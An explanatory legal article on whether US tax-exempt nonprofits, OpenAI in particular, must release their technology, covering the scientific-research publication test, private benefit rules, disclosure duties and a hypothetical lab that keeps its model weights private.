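# Must a tax-exempt nonprofit release its technology? US law and the case of OpenAI

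## Tax exemption, nonprofit corporations and the ways to release an AI model

A tax-exempt nonprofit in the United States has no general legal duty to release its technology. A museum or a school that owes no income tax can write software, keep the source code private and charge people to use it. But if an exemption rests on scientific research, tax law applies a publication test to some kinds of that research. Otherwise, whether an organisation must publish anything depends mostly on its own documents and promises. Its founders may have written a commitment to openness into its founding documents, or its managers may have promised openness to donors in return for their money.

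OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the best-known case. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and its certificate of incorporation included a line about seeking to open-source technology. Today a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit sells access to OpenAI's strongest models, which the public cannot download. The complaint that OpenAI owes the public its technology because it is a nonprofit mixes several bodies of law that first need to be separated.

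### Who creates, exempts and supervises a nonprofit

The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains that "nonprofit" and "tax-exempt" mean different things. State law creates nonprofit corporations, which typically have no shareholders and generally may not distribute their assets to the people who control them. Federal law determines whether they owe income tax. A nonprofit that doesn't meet the federal conditions for exemption is taxable but remains a nonprofit.

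OpenAI was a nonprofit corporation for almost eleven months before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, ruled on its tax status. OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's charity registry includes that certificate. It applied for federal exemption on 1 September 2016, and the IRS granted the exemption in a letter dated 3 November.

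The states, chiefly through their attorneys general, supervise what a charity does with its property. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring, sets out the office's powers to supervise charitable trusts, enforce compliance with articles of incorporation and protect charitable assets. Those powers extend to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so OpenAI answers to California as well as to Delaware. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, called the two attorneys general OpenAI's primary regulators and the public its beneficiaries. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charitable nature of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition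 for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petitioners had serious misconceptions about its charitable focus and the legal framework. That October the attorney general agreed, subject to conditions, not to object to the restructuring.

Tax officials must interpret a charity's articles under the law of the state that chartered it. The IRS must also notify state officials when it refuses to recognise an organisation as a charity or finds that an existing charity no longer qualifies.

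The IRS and an attorney general have different remedies, and the difference matters to anyone who wants a model published. If the IRS revokes an exemption, the organisation starts paying income tax and its donors lose their deductions, but revocation does not require it to release any technology. An attorney general, by contrast, can try to hold a charity to its stated purposes.

### What an organisation must do to stay exempt

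Section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, lists the main kinds of exempt organisation. OpenAI's nonprofit is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the category for bodies with charitable, educational, scientific, religious and similar purposes. A 501(c)(4) organisation exists to promote social welfare. Both kinds can do charitable work, but gifts to a 501(c)(3) organisation are usually tax-deductible and gifts to a 501(c)(4) organisation generally are not. In exchange for this advantage, a 501(c)(3) organisation must keep its lobbying within tight limits and cannot take any part in election campaigns. According to the IRS, a 501(c)(4) organisation can make lobbying its main activity if the legislation relates to its programmes.

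To qualify under 501(c)(3), a body must be both "organised" and "operated" exclusively for exempt purposes. A Treasury regulation, the Internal Revenue Service's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), gives the details.

The organisational test concerns only the founding documents. The articles must limit the organisation to exempt purposes, must not expressly empower it to do more than an insubstantial amount of anything else, and must dedicate its assets to an exempt purpose if it dissolves, though state law can meet this last requirement where the articles are silent. An organisation whose articles allow it to run a manufacturing business fails the test even if it never runs one. The stated purposes can be as broad as those in the statute, and "charitable purposes" alone is ordinarily enough. A founder can therefore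 pass the test without mentioning technology. OpenAI's founders did mention it, which the IRS did not require, so any duty that follows comes from their choice to include it.

Under the operational test, an organisation must engage primarily in activities that accomplish its exempt purposes, and no more than an insubstantial part of its activities may serve other purposes. No fixed percentage defines "insubstantial". Despite the statutory word "exclusively", a charity can run a business as a substantial part of its activities if the business furthers the exempt purpose and the organisation's primary purpose is not to carry on an unrelated trade. Selling access to a model therefore does not automatically disqualify an organisation from exemption. Outside the special rules for scientific research, the operational test does not depend on whether the public can obtain a copy of what the organisation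 makes.

### Private inurement and private benefit

Two further bans are more relevant to technology because they govern who may profit from a charity's property. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) distinguishes them by who gains. Private inurement is a gain to an insider, meaning someone with control or influence over the organisation, whatever their title. The statute forbids it outright, and the IRS treats any amount as grounds for revoking the exemption. Private benefit is a gain to any private interest, insider or not. The IRS tolerates an incidental amount, which it weighs against the public good the activity does.

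One of the regulation's worked examples describes an arrangement that could also arise with software. A nonprofit exists to teach a training programme, and a company owned by the nonprofit's president holds all the rights to it. The nonprofit pays royalties for a licence, and when the licence ends it must give the company, free of charge, any new course materials it has written. The nonprofit does not qualify for tax exemption, even if the royalties are reasonable, because its sole activity benefits the president and the company.

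The problem in that example is who receives the value, not that the course materials are secret, and the law does not prescribe publishing them as the remedy. The same is true of the penalties short of revocation. Suppose a public charity (a 501(c)(3) organisation with broad public support) sells one of its directors software worth $10 million for $4 million. The director owes an excise tax of 25 per cent of the $6 million excess benefit, or $1.5 million, and a further 200 per cent, or $12 million, if the transaction is not corrected within the period allowed. A manager who knowingly took part owes 10 per cent of the excess benefit, capped in this case at $20,000. The director can avoid the 200 per cent tax by making good the charity's loss within that period, and the software can stay private.

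Private foundations, which typically get their money from a few donors, face stricter rules. Most of their dealings with insiders are taxed, even at a fair price. The inurement ban and the excess-benefit tax also apply to social welfare organisations.

### What exempt organisations must show the public

The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 6104* requires nearly every tax-exempt organisation to let anyone inspect its application for exemption, the supporting papers, the IRS's replies, and its annual returns for the past three years. The organisation must also provide copies, immediately if someone asks in person and within 30 days if they ask in writing, and may charge only a reasonable fee for copying and postage. An organisation that posts the documents online need not supply individual copies.

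The documents that a tax-exempt nonprofit must disclose to the public concern money and governance. The annual return, usually Form 990, covers income, spending, assets, officers and related organisations. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* lists the application forms and the variants of the return, and none of them requires source code or a model's weights.

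Congress also explicitly protected technical secrets. If an organisation asks, the Treasury must withhold any part of the application's supporting papers that relates to a trade secret, patent, process, style of work or apparatus, provided that disclosure would harm the organisation. This is good evidence against a general duty to release technology, because it would be odd to protect these secrets if exempt organisations had no right to keep them. The exception covers only the filings, however, so it cannot cancel a duty that arises elsewhere.

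The filings can provide evidence of promises. OpenAI gave its 2016 application to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In the application, OpenAI told the IRS that it would regularly publish research results and make its software available to everyone "under open source software licenses". It also said that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products, and that it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. Keeping ownership is compatible with open licensing, because an open-source licence is a permission that the owner grants. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that an organisation whose plans change has to report this on its annual returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

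A researcher may find no comparable document for a 501(c)(4) organisation. These organisations generally do not have to apply for exemption. They must notify the IRS that they exist, but they do not have to show that notice to the public.

Section 6104 also does not apply to a for-profit company that an exempt organisation controls. OpenAI's for-profit company must publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, but that obligation comes from the agreement with California's attorney general, which does not require it to publish code or weights.

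### What "release" can mean

A developer makes a model by running training code over a large body of data. The process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well, and the finished weights are what a computer needs in order to run it. A developer can release any of these parts and keep the others:

- A paper describes a method or a result. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, on which most current language models build, in "Attention Is All You Need".
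- Source code lets other programmers run and change the software. OpenAI published Gym, a toolkit for testing learning programs, in 2016.
- Weights let anyone with suitable hardware run the model itself. OpenAI put the weights of its two gpt-oss models online in August 2025, without the data it had trained them on.
- Training data lets others study what went into a model, or train a new one. The Pile, a large text collection that the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, is an example.
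- Paid access lets a customer send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. OpenAI began offering its GPT-3 model this way in 2020.

A promise can require one of these forms of release without requiring another. A laboratory that promises to publish its research could keep its word by publishing only papers. One that promises to distribute its technology might argue that selling access counts as distribution.

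The term "open source" doesn't settle the matter, because people disagree about what it means for an AI model. For ordinary software, it fairly consistently means that the source code is available under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. But code is only a small part of a model. Someone who has the weights, or trained parameters, can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it or check what the developer trained it on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, issued one for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, but not in every case the data itself, and some free-software advocates objected that this was too permissive. Meta described its Llama models as open source, although their licence required the very largest companies to ask for permission.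 "Open weights" is the safer term for a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's founders wrote about open-sourcing technology in 2015, years before this argument started, so it is harder to tell what they meant.

### OpenAI's legal forms

OpenAI has taken three legal forms, and a claim about its duties can be true of one but not another. The nonprofit has existed throughout. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, the company, to raise money, and capped what investors could earn. By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to remove the caps, arguing in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors putting in such large sums needed conventional shares. The restructuring it announced on 28 October 2025 gave investors conventional shares, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirms that every holder now has regular equity. The shareholdings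 below come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and date from the closing of that deal.

| Date | The nonprofit | The company | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation without stock; 501(c)(3) status from the IRS in November 2016 | None | None |
| 2019 | OpenAI, Inc., in control of the company | A capped-profit partnership, later a limited liability company | Returns stop at a fixed multiple; any excess goes to the nonprofit |
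| October 2025 | The same corporation, renamed the OpenAI Foundation; appoints the company's board and holds 26% of its shares, plus a warrant for more | OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation | Ordinary shares with no cap: Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% |

The tax exemption belongs to the nonprofit. The company that sells the models is a for-profit business with no exemption, so even if the nonprofit clearly had a duty to release its technology, applying that duty to the models would require a further legal basis.

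### The questions in order

Whether OpenAI or any other nonprofit developer must release its technology depends first on the ground for its tax exemption, which determines the tax rules that apply. It also depends on the organisation's own commitments, its affiliates and the laws that bind every developer.

1. Does the exemption rest on scientific research that the organisation must publish?
2. If it rests on charitable, educational or social welfare work instead, does that ground carry any duty to release?
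3. What do the founding documents commit the organisation to, and has the wording changed?
4. Does a broad mission, such as benefiting humanity, require release when no specific clause does?
5. If the nonprofit has a duty, does it bind the company that holds the technology?
6. Who has standing to enforce a promise of openness, including one made to donors?
7. What must the developer disclose under laws that apply whatever its legal form?

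## Checking whether the exemption rests on research that must be published

Section 501(c)(3) lists "scientific" among its exempt purposes, and the publication test applies to organisations that rely on that word. The test is the closest federal tax law comes to a duty to release technology. It matters for OpenAI, which described itself to California's charity registry as a "scientific research organization" and, in its 2016 tax application, promised to publish regularly. But a scientific organisation can qualify in several ways, some of which don't involve publication. An organisation that fails the test owes tax or, in a bad case, loses its exemption, but nobody can use the test to make it publish.

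### Three ways for research to count as public

The IRS regulation that sets out the organisational and operational tests also defines scientific research. *Intellectual Property*, a 1999 training text for IRS staff by Darling and Friedlander, reprints a 1986 IRS article that breaks the definition into the questions of whether the activity is scientific, whether it is research, and whether it is in the public interest. Applied work qualifies as readily as basic science. The definition excludes work that companies ordinarily do in the course of business, such as routine product testing or designing equipment.

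Under the regulation, research is in the public interest if any one of these is true:

- The organisation makes the results available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulae.
- It does the research for the federal government, a state or a local government.
- It directs the research toward benefiting the public. The regulation gives four examples: research that helps to educate college or university students; research to obtain scientific information, which then appears in a form open to the interested public; research to find a cure for a disease; and research to attract industry to an area or keep it there.

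The word "or" joins the three, so meeting any one of them is enough. A laboratory that works only for government agencies meets the public-interest condition even if none of its reports are released. The social-science organisation in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60* (1965) had a stronger case, because the agencies it worked for cleared over 90 per cent of its reports' contents for the public. The regulation requires no such proportion.

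Even research directed toward benefiting the public does not always have to be published. Only one of the four examples mentions publication, and the 1986 article concludes that the other three do not require it. An organisation looking for a cure could therefore keep its findings to itself. But it can be hard to tell whether research fits one of these examples. Darling and Friedlander describe a hypothetical institute that works on early detection of skin cancer, which they say may count as diagnosis rather than cure. To be safe, the institute would want to publish its findings.

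A federal court read the regulation the same way in *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1983). The institute, a nonprofit in Kansas City, did contract research for companies, which owned the reports. It sued for the return of $461,958 in tax on some 1,218 projects from 1962 to 1970. The government argued, among other things, that the results had to be generally available to all affected businesses. Judge Sachs disagreed, reasoning that if research to encourage industry also had to be published, the regulation would have no need to list it separately. He also accepted testimony that the region benefited when a sponsor applied the research, and that published papers contributed little to that benefit. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 1984. The 1986 IRS article calls the decision too generous and argues that each project should have to show its own specific benefit to the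 region, but it agrees with the judge about publication.

A nonprofit AI laboratory could therefore, in principle, qualify without publishing anything, by doing research for local industry or building a model to find a cure for a disease. A laboratory that builds general-purpose models would find this harder. It could argue that its work benefits the public in some way outside the four examples, since the list is not complete. But according to the 1986 article, such benefits will generally be "too ill-defined, remote, or conjectural", and a promise that advanced AI will one day help everyone seems vulnerable to that objection. Such a laboratory would most naturally rely on the example about published scientific information, and it would then have to publish.

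### The rule on patents, copyrights, processes and formulae

A separate clause can disqualify an organisation whose research otherwise looks public. Under the regulation, an organisation does not count as a scientific organisation if it owns or controls more than an insubstantial share of the patents, copyrights, processes and formulae from its research *and* does not make that share available to the public.

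Both conditions have to be true. An organisation can own everything it invents, as long as it offers licences on a nondiscriminatory basis. The regulation doesn't require the licences to be free, so charging every applicant the same royalty should be acceptable.

As an exception, an organisation may give one person the sole right to use an invention if this is the only practicable way for the invention to benefit the public. The 1986 article gives the example of a drug with a very small market. No manufacturer will pay to set up production if a competitor can then take half the customers, so without an exclusive licence no patient gets the drug. Even under this exception, the research must qualify as government work or as work directed toward benefiting the public.

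Oddly, this rule applies only to rights that the organisation keeps. Research directed toward benefiting the public still qualifies even if a commercial sponsor takes all the patents. A laboratory therefore risks its exemption if it keeps its patents and refuses to license them, but not if it assigns them to a sponsor and publishes its findings.

The regulation also excludes organisations that do research only for their own creators, unless those creators are themselves charities. In a 1978 case, fifteen oil, chemical and metallurgical companies had set up a nonprofit to study solid particles in industrial emissions. The nonprofit told the IRS that it would publish its findings promptly, but its bylaws barred member companies from publishing the technical data or passing it to outsiders. The agency's lawyers relied on the bylaws and concluded that the nonprofit didn't qualify.

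Nobody knows how strictly a court would apply the rule on retained patents and processes. The 1986 article reports finding no case decided under the rule and no precedent on the exception for exclusive licences. Darling and Friedlander reprinted both statements unchanged in 1999.

### What counts as adequate and timely publication

The main authority on publication is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976). A revenue ruling is the agency's published view of how the law applies to a particular set of facts, and courts give it some weight. This one concerns an exempt scientific organisation that does research under contract for private companies. The sponsor pays for each project and receives the results and any patents.

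The ruling covers two ways of handling those projects. In Situation 1, the organisation publishes the results during the project or reasonably soon after it ends. If the results include something patentable, the organisation delays publication until the sponsor has had a reasonable opportunity to secure the rights, for instance by filing an application. The IRS held that this research is in the public interest, even though the sponsor owns any resulting patent.

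In Situation 2, the sponsor asks the organisation to keep the research secret. Sometimes the organisation agrees never to publish, because the sponsor wants to keep a process or technical data from competitors. In other cases, the sponsor eventually wants a patent but delays applying so that it can control when the public learns of the work, and the organisation publishes nothing meanwhile. The IRS held that neither arrangement meets the publication test.

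Publication must be adequate and timely. To be adequate, it must go beyond what a patent would reveal and disclose "substantially all of the information concerning the results" useful or beneficial to the interested public. A press release or a table of test scores would not be enough. To be timely, it must come as soon after the research ends as is reasonably possible without endangering the sponsor's patent or copyright. The ruling sets no deadline in months, but it mentions the patent law of the time, under which an inventor could lose the right to a patent by publishing a description more than twelve months before applying. The permitted delay therefore depends on how long a reasonably diligent applicant would need, and a sponsor cannot extend it by delaying its application.

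Sponsored research kept secret for business reasons does not qualify for the exemption, because the IRS accepts sponsored research for what it adds to the public's scientific knowledge. The company gets what it paid for whether or not anyone else learns the results. If the organisation withholds them from the public, it has simply sold the company a service.

The ruling deals with sponsored research, and a laboratory funded by donations is in a slightly different position. But the test comes from the regulation's example about published information, which doesn't distinguish between donors' money and a sponsor's, so the IRS would probably ask such a laboratory for the same kind of publication.

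### Why publication alone may not be enough

The IRS reached different decisions on two organisations whose results could be published. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 71-506* (1971) exempted a society of heating and air-conditioning engineers that ran its own laboratory, studied matters such as heat flow and solar radiation, and gave all its findings to the public. The society had no financial interest in the findings, and its certificate of incorporation forbade commercial testing. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS refused an exemption to an organisation that tested new drugs for pharmaceutical companies, although journals were free to publish its results. Drug companies need such trials before they can sell a product, so the agency classed the work as an ordinary part of their business, regardless of the testers' qualifications.

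The IRS treats medical research differently when the researchers choose the questions. In *Rev. Rul. 69-526* (1969), it exempted a group of heart specialists who studied patients to develop new treatments and published their results and procedures in journals, lectures and film strips. It did so even though the doctors gained prestige. The IRS cited both the search for a cure and the publication, though it could have relied on the search alone.

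The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-1* (1965) is the least favourable to anyone who builds technology. A foundation funded the development of labour-saving farm machines, patented the successful ones in its own name and licensed manufacturers to build them, sometimes exclusively. It spent the royalties on developing more machines. The IRS held that designing machinery in this way was a commercial activity, not scientific research, and that the restricted licences chiefly benefited the manufacturers who received them and the public only indirectly.

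Read literally, that ruling would cover a good deal of AI engineering. The courts have been more lenient. In the Midwest case, Judge Sachs treated the development of prototypes as research and confined "ordinary testing" to repetitive work that checks whether an item meets a specification. According to the 1986 article, he would probably not have accepted the IRS's reasoning about the farm machines. The IRS has nevertheless kept its stricter approach to testing. Its *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017) relies on the drug-testing ruling of 1968 to refuse an exemption to an organisation running clinical trials for companies.

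Giving software away doesn't guarantee an exemption either. In the 1990s the IRS approved several organisations that developed open-source software, and in 2003 it recognised the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. Since about 2012, however, the agency has issued a series of refusals that treat open-source development as a non-exempt purpose, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *IRS Continues to Close Open Source Software Out of Tax Exempt Universe*. In *Determination Letter 202126024* (2021), the IRS turned down a health-research organisation that offered its software free to doctors, nurses and pharmacists. All of the organisation's revenue came from three service contracts, and the agency found that free software did not in itself further a charitable purpose. Such letters bind only the organisation concerned, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea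 that the exemption rewards openness.

### What an organisation pays for secrecy

An organisation that fails the publication test on a few projects usually keeps its exemption. The IRS treats those projects as an unrelated business, and under the U.S. Code (2023) the organisation pays the ordinary corporate rate on the profit, currently 21 per cent. A laboratory that charges a sponsor $5 million for a secret project that costs it $4 million would owe about $210,000 in tax and could keep the results secret.

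The exemption itself is at risk if such projects take up a substantial part of the organisation's money and time, because the IRS could argue that the organisation has a substantial commercial purpose. Darling and Friedlander mention that the organisation could avoid this risk by moving the commercial work into a separate for-profit subsidiary. It is a separate question whether the law would then attribute the subsidiary's research to its parent.

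Often there isn't even a tax bill, because Congress excluded several kinds of income from the tax on unrelated business.

| Type of income | Who can exclude it | Must the results be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Research for federal, state or local government, section 512(b)(7) | Any exempt organisation | No |
| Research for any customer, section 512(b)(8) | Colleges, universities and hospitals | No |
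| Research for any customer, section 512(b)(9) | Organisations operated primarily for fundamental research | Yes, freely available to the general public |
| Royalties, section 512(b)(2) | Any exempt organisation | No |

Of these exclusions, only the one for fundamental research depends on openness. Research done mainly for a commercial or industrial application does not count as fundamental, so a laboratory that develops products could not use the exclusion even if it published its results. An organisation that stops publishing loses this exclusion, which is less serious than losing its tax exemption.

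Under the royalty exclusion, an exempt organisation can keep its research secret and still owe no tax on the income from it. The 1986 article describes an exempt research organisation that developed an add-on for a company's medical diagnostic machine for a fee of 5 per cent of the net sales, and never published the results. The IRS decided that the project was not research in the public interest and was an unrelated business. The organisation still owed no tax on the fee because it was a royalty.

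Anyone who wants to check a particular organisation can follow the IRS's *Audit Technique Guide* for scientific bodies. It directs examiners to check minutes and agreements for who controls the patents and processes, and project contracts for whether the results will be public. Examiners also look at how the organisation chooses its projects, and for signs that a company controls it, such as shared directors, shared staff or large, regular donations from one firm. One passage in the guide wrongly suggests that delaying publication until a sponsor secures a patent is itself a violation, although the 1976 ruling plainly allows it. An older version in the IRS manual correctly limits the problem to delay significantly beyond the time reasonably necessary to establish ownership.

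### Why universities can license inventions exclusively

Universities routinely patent what their researchers invent and license it to companies, and they keep their tax exemption. In 1987 researchers at Purdue University discovered that a material made from pig intestines helped wounds heal. The university licensed two companies to use it in orthopaedics. A third company bought an option on every other use except hernia repair, which a fourth was developing under its own licence.

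Federal policy encourages nonprofits to license their inventions. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities and other nonprofits the rights to inventions they make with federal grants, in the expectation that they will license them to businesses. Darling and Friedlander go further and call the proper exploitation of intellectual property a fiduciary duty, comparable to managing an endowment. On that view, a charity that gave away a valuable invention without thinking about it might have to justify that decision.

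The tax rules also favour universities. A university is exempt because it educates students, so it does not need to qualify as a scientific organisation, and the rule on retained patents denies only scientific status. The regulation even lets it do some research that serves no exempt purpose, as long as such research is not its primary purpose. Its research income is not taxed under section 512(b)(8), even when, as the National Academies' *Technology Commercialization* (1998) explains, it sells research simply to make money. A university could still violate the ban on private benefit by giving one company an exclusive licence on overly generous terms, and Darling and Friedlander would expect it to show that no other arrangement was practical.

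An independent laboratory does not automatically get the same treatment. In 1983 the agency's lawyers considered a research institute set up by a state university, with a board controlled by the same people. They concluded that the institute could not use the university exclusion because it was a separate corporation with no students or faculty of its own. Two years later the Tax Court refused an exemption to the Washington Research Foundation because it found an overriding commercial purpose. The foundation planned to patent and license the University of Washington's inventions and, after covering its costs, pass the royalties back to the university.

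### An invented case: public papers, private weights

Suppose a nonprofit called Northlake is tax-exempt as a scientific organisation. Donors give it $30 million to train a language model. It publishes a long paper on the model's design, training method, training data and test results, but keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. Has Northlake met the publication test?

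No ruling, court decision or scholarly article appears to apply these rules to model weights, so the answer has to come from the wording of the rules and from how they have been applied to older technologies.

In ordinary language, the weights are a result of the research, and arguably the main one. Northlake probably couldn't qualify by making its results available to everyone if it kept the weights private. But that is only one of the three ways to qualify, and Northlake can instead argue that it did the research to obtain scientific information and has published that information in its paper.

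The next question is whether the paper discloses enough. Under Ruling 76-296, Northlake must disclose substantially all the useful information *concerning* the results, which may not require handing over the results themselves. A metallurgist who develops a new alloy can publish its composition and heat treatment without sending out samples. The comparison is imperfect because weights, unlike an alloy, are purely information, and Northlake could copy them at almost no cost. Few readers could spend $30 million to reproduce the model. Northlake still seems to have the better argument, provided that its paper would let a well-funded team repeat the work. If the paper had left out the training data and the method, it would probably be inadequate whether or not Northlake released the weights.

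Northlake also has to deal with the rule on retained patents, copyrights, processes and formulae. Each of those words covers a different part of the model:

- Northlake has a copyright in the source code that its staff wrote. Whether anyone has a copyright in weights is unsettled, since US law requires a human author and an algorithm sets the numbers.
- The training method is a process. Northlake has described it in the paper, but if it kept the details secret or patented the method and refused licences, the rule could apply.
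- A model is literally a mathematical formula with billions of constants filled in. The officials who wrote the regulation around 1960 were more likely thinking of chemical recipes, but the comparison still works reasonably well. Someone who knows a recipe's ingredients but not their quantities cannot make the product, and someone who knows a model's design but not its weights cannot run it.

"Formula" is therefore the word most likely to cover the weights. If it does, Northlake could argue that it makes the formula available by selling access to everyone at the same price, since the regulation does not require free access. But someone with a patent licence can use the invention independently, while Northlake's customers only get answers from a machine that Northlake controls. They can't inspect the formula or adapt it as they wish. Northlake could also argue that the weights are an insubstantial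 portion of what its research has produced. That might work for a laboratory that had released nine of its ten models, but seems unlikely to work for a laboratory with only one. The regulation doesn't specify whether to measure the portion by number or by value.

Northlake's sales raise a separate tax question, and the Midwest case involved similar facts. The institute had developed a solid lubricant for the space programme and later charged other companies to apply it to their parts. It also rented out time on its IBM 360 computer. Judge Sachs held that both activities were taxable. The lubricant came from research, but customers were paying to have it applied, not for research. Selling access to a finished model looks very similar.

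Northlake would have to show that the sales contribute importantly to its scientific work, for example because it studies how the model fails in use. In 1971 the Tax Court accepted a similar argument from a foundation that made and sold pyrometric cones, which potters use to judge a kiln's heat, because the sales helped it improve ceramics. Northlake could also license the weights to a company for royalties, which are not taxable as long as it does not have to provide services as well. If it licensed only one company, though, it would need the exception for exclusive rights.

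### Secrecy for safety

Now suppose Northlake keeps the weights private because it fears criminals would use them to write malicious software. Ruling 76-296 rejects secrecy that serves a sponsor's business interest. Northlake has no such sponsor, so the ruling might not apply to it.

The reasoning behind the ruling is less helpful to Northlake. Sponsored research qualifies because publishing it adds to public knowledge, which withholding information doesn't do, whatever the motive. Northlake also can't easily argue that dangerous details would not be "beneficial" to the public, because the ruling requires publication of information that is useful *or* beneficial, and the details would certainly be useful. The rule on retained processes and formulae has no exception for safety either.

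Northlake could respond in three ways. It could publish everything except the dangerous part and argue that this is "substantially all" of the useful information. This is probably its best argument, and it is stronger if Northlake withholds a list of security flaws than if it withholds a whole model. It could do the hazardous research for a government agency, in which case the public-interest condition does not depend on publication. It could also argue that preventing harm is itself a public benefit, since the regulation's four examples are not exhaustive, but it would need evidence of a specific danger to answer the objection that the benefit is conjectural.

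Northlake could make a more inventive argument using the exception for exclusive rights. It might say that if wide release would do more harm than good, giving the model to a single trustworthy operator is the only practicable way for the model to benefit the public. The regulation can be read that way. However, the example in the 1986 article concerns an invention that nobody would produce without an exclusive licence, whereas many companies would willingly run a valuable model.

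The motives are likely to be mixed. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's design and training in 2023. If Northlake gave a similar explanation, an IRS examiner would want to see board minutes and contracts from before anyone asked about its tax status. The safety explanation is credible if the minutes show that the board discussed the danger and the laboratory gives vetted outside researchers access to the weights. It is much less credible if only paying customers can get the weights.

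## Checking the other grounds: charitable, educational and social welfare organisations

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation states charitable and educational purposes, not scientific ones. The publication test applies only to organisations that rely on scientific research, so a nonprofit exempt on another ground has to check the requirements of that ground. None of the charitable, educational or social welfare grounds requires an organisation to publish software. Some nonprofits have asked whether giving software away is enough to qualify for an exemption, and since about 2010 the IRS has usually said no.

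### What charitable and educational bodies must do

The 501(c)(3) regulation uses "charitable" in its ordinary legal sense, which includes relieving poverty, advancing education or science, maintaining public buildings and works, and lessening the burdens of government. "Educational" means training individuals to develop their capabilities, or instructing the public on subjects useful to the individual and beneficial to the community. Both definitions concern what an organisation does for people, and neither mentions source code or patents.

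So a charity that writes software to teach poor children to read qualifies for exemption because it teaches them, and it can keep the code private.

In 1954 the Tax Court took a similar approach to Forest Press, which developed the Dewey Decimal system for classifying library books. More than 90 per cent of US libraries had adopted the system. Forest Press owned the rights and licensed them to others, but the court held that it was charitable because the system was an important aid to education and research. In a letter to a software developer, the IRS (2019) accepted that Forest Press had served the public interest and benefited private persons only incidentally.

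A laboratory might try to avoid the publication test by calling its research charitable, since the advancement of science is a listed charitable purpose. The IRS would probably still apply the rules for scientific organisations, because otherwise any laboratory could avoid them by relabelling its research. The ban on private benefit would also apply whatever the research was called, so a charity that built a secret model mainly for one company's use would risk losing its tax exemption.

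### What "social welfare" requires

A 501(c)(4) organisation must primarily promote the common good and general welfare of the people of a community. The IRS has accepted a volunteer fire company, a rush-hour bus service and a group that cleaned up oil spills in a city port. An organisation does not promote social welfare by doing business with the general public in the way a for-profit company would.

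The rules on scientific research interpret the word "scientific" in section 501(c)(3). Section 501(c)(4), which covers social welfare organisations, doesn't contain that word, so a social welfare organisation could keep its research secret without failing the publication test. It would still have to show that the community benefited, and it would have to raise money without offering donors a deduction.

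In *Determination Letter 201507025* (2015), the IRS refused tax exemption to a developer of encryption software for human rights activists and journalists, without relying on the scientific-research rules. The developer published all its code under open-source licences. Nearly all its income came from a contract to write software for a public charity, at a price that at least covered its costs. The IRS held that developing software is ordinarily a commercial activity, and that charging no licence fee only made the product more competitive. It also saw no real difference between this contract work and what for-profit firms sell, even though the customers were mostly charities.

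The IRS also objected that the developer's users were all over the world, and that the world is not a "community". This seems the weakest part of the decision. The IRS took its definition of a community, a place that roughly matches a unit of government, from a ruling about homeowners' associations. That definition makes sense for deciding whether a housing estate serves the wider public, but it is an odd test for software that anyone can download.

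The IRS has not applied it consistently either. Aaron Williamson, a lawyer who advised open-source groups on their applications, reviewed the agency's decisions for the Open Source Initiative. In *FOSS Nonprofits* (FOSS stands for free and open-source software), he reports that the IRS approved the Open Source Geospatial Foundation as a social welfare organisation, and he lists the LEAP Encryption Access Project among the refusals. LEAP was probably the applicant in the 2015 letter, because its work closely fits the facts given there.

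### Disclosure and lobbying by 501(c)(4) organisations

A new social welfare organisation must notify the IRS within 60 days of its formation, and after that its main disclosure is the annual return. The public copy omits donors' names, and since 2020 these organisations have generally not had to give the names to the IRS either, although they must keep a record of them. An organisation that normally takes in more than $100,000 a year must also state in its fundraising appeals that gifts are not deductible as charitable contributions. None of these duties requires an organisation to disclose its technology.

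Social welfare organisations are useful in AI politics because they can lobby more freely than public charities, which must keep their lobbying within limits. A charity that wants to do more may set up a separate 501(c)(4) organisation. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a sister 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group linked to the political committee Leading the Future, campaigns for a single national framework in place of separate state laws.

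Social welfare organisations can also support candidates, as long as this is not their primary activity. Such groups mostly produce advertisements and policy proposals, so they seldom have a model to release.

### The IRS's watch list for open-source applicants

For many years, nonprofits that wrote open-source software could expect the IRS to approve their applications for tax exemption. That changed in early 2010, when the agency began sending its examiners a "be on the lookout" list, a spreadsheet of the types of applicant they should refer to their managers. Open-source software was on the list, with the explanation that the members of such organisations were usually businesses or technicians who made money from the software.

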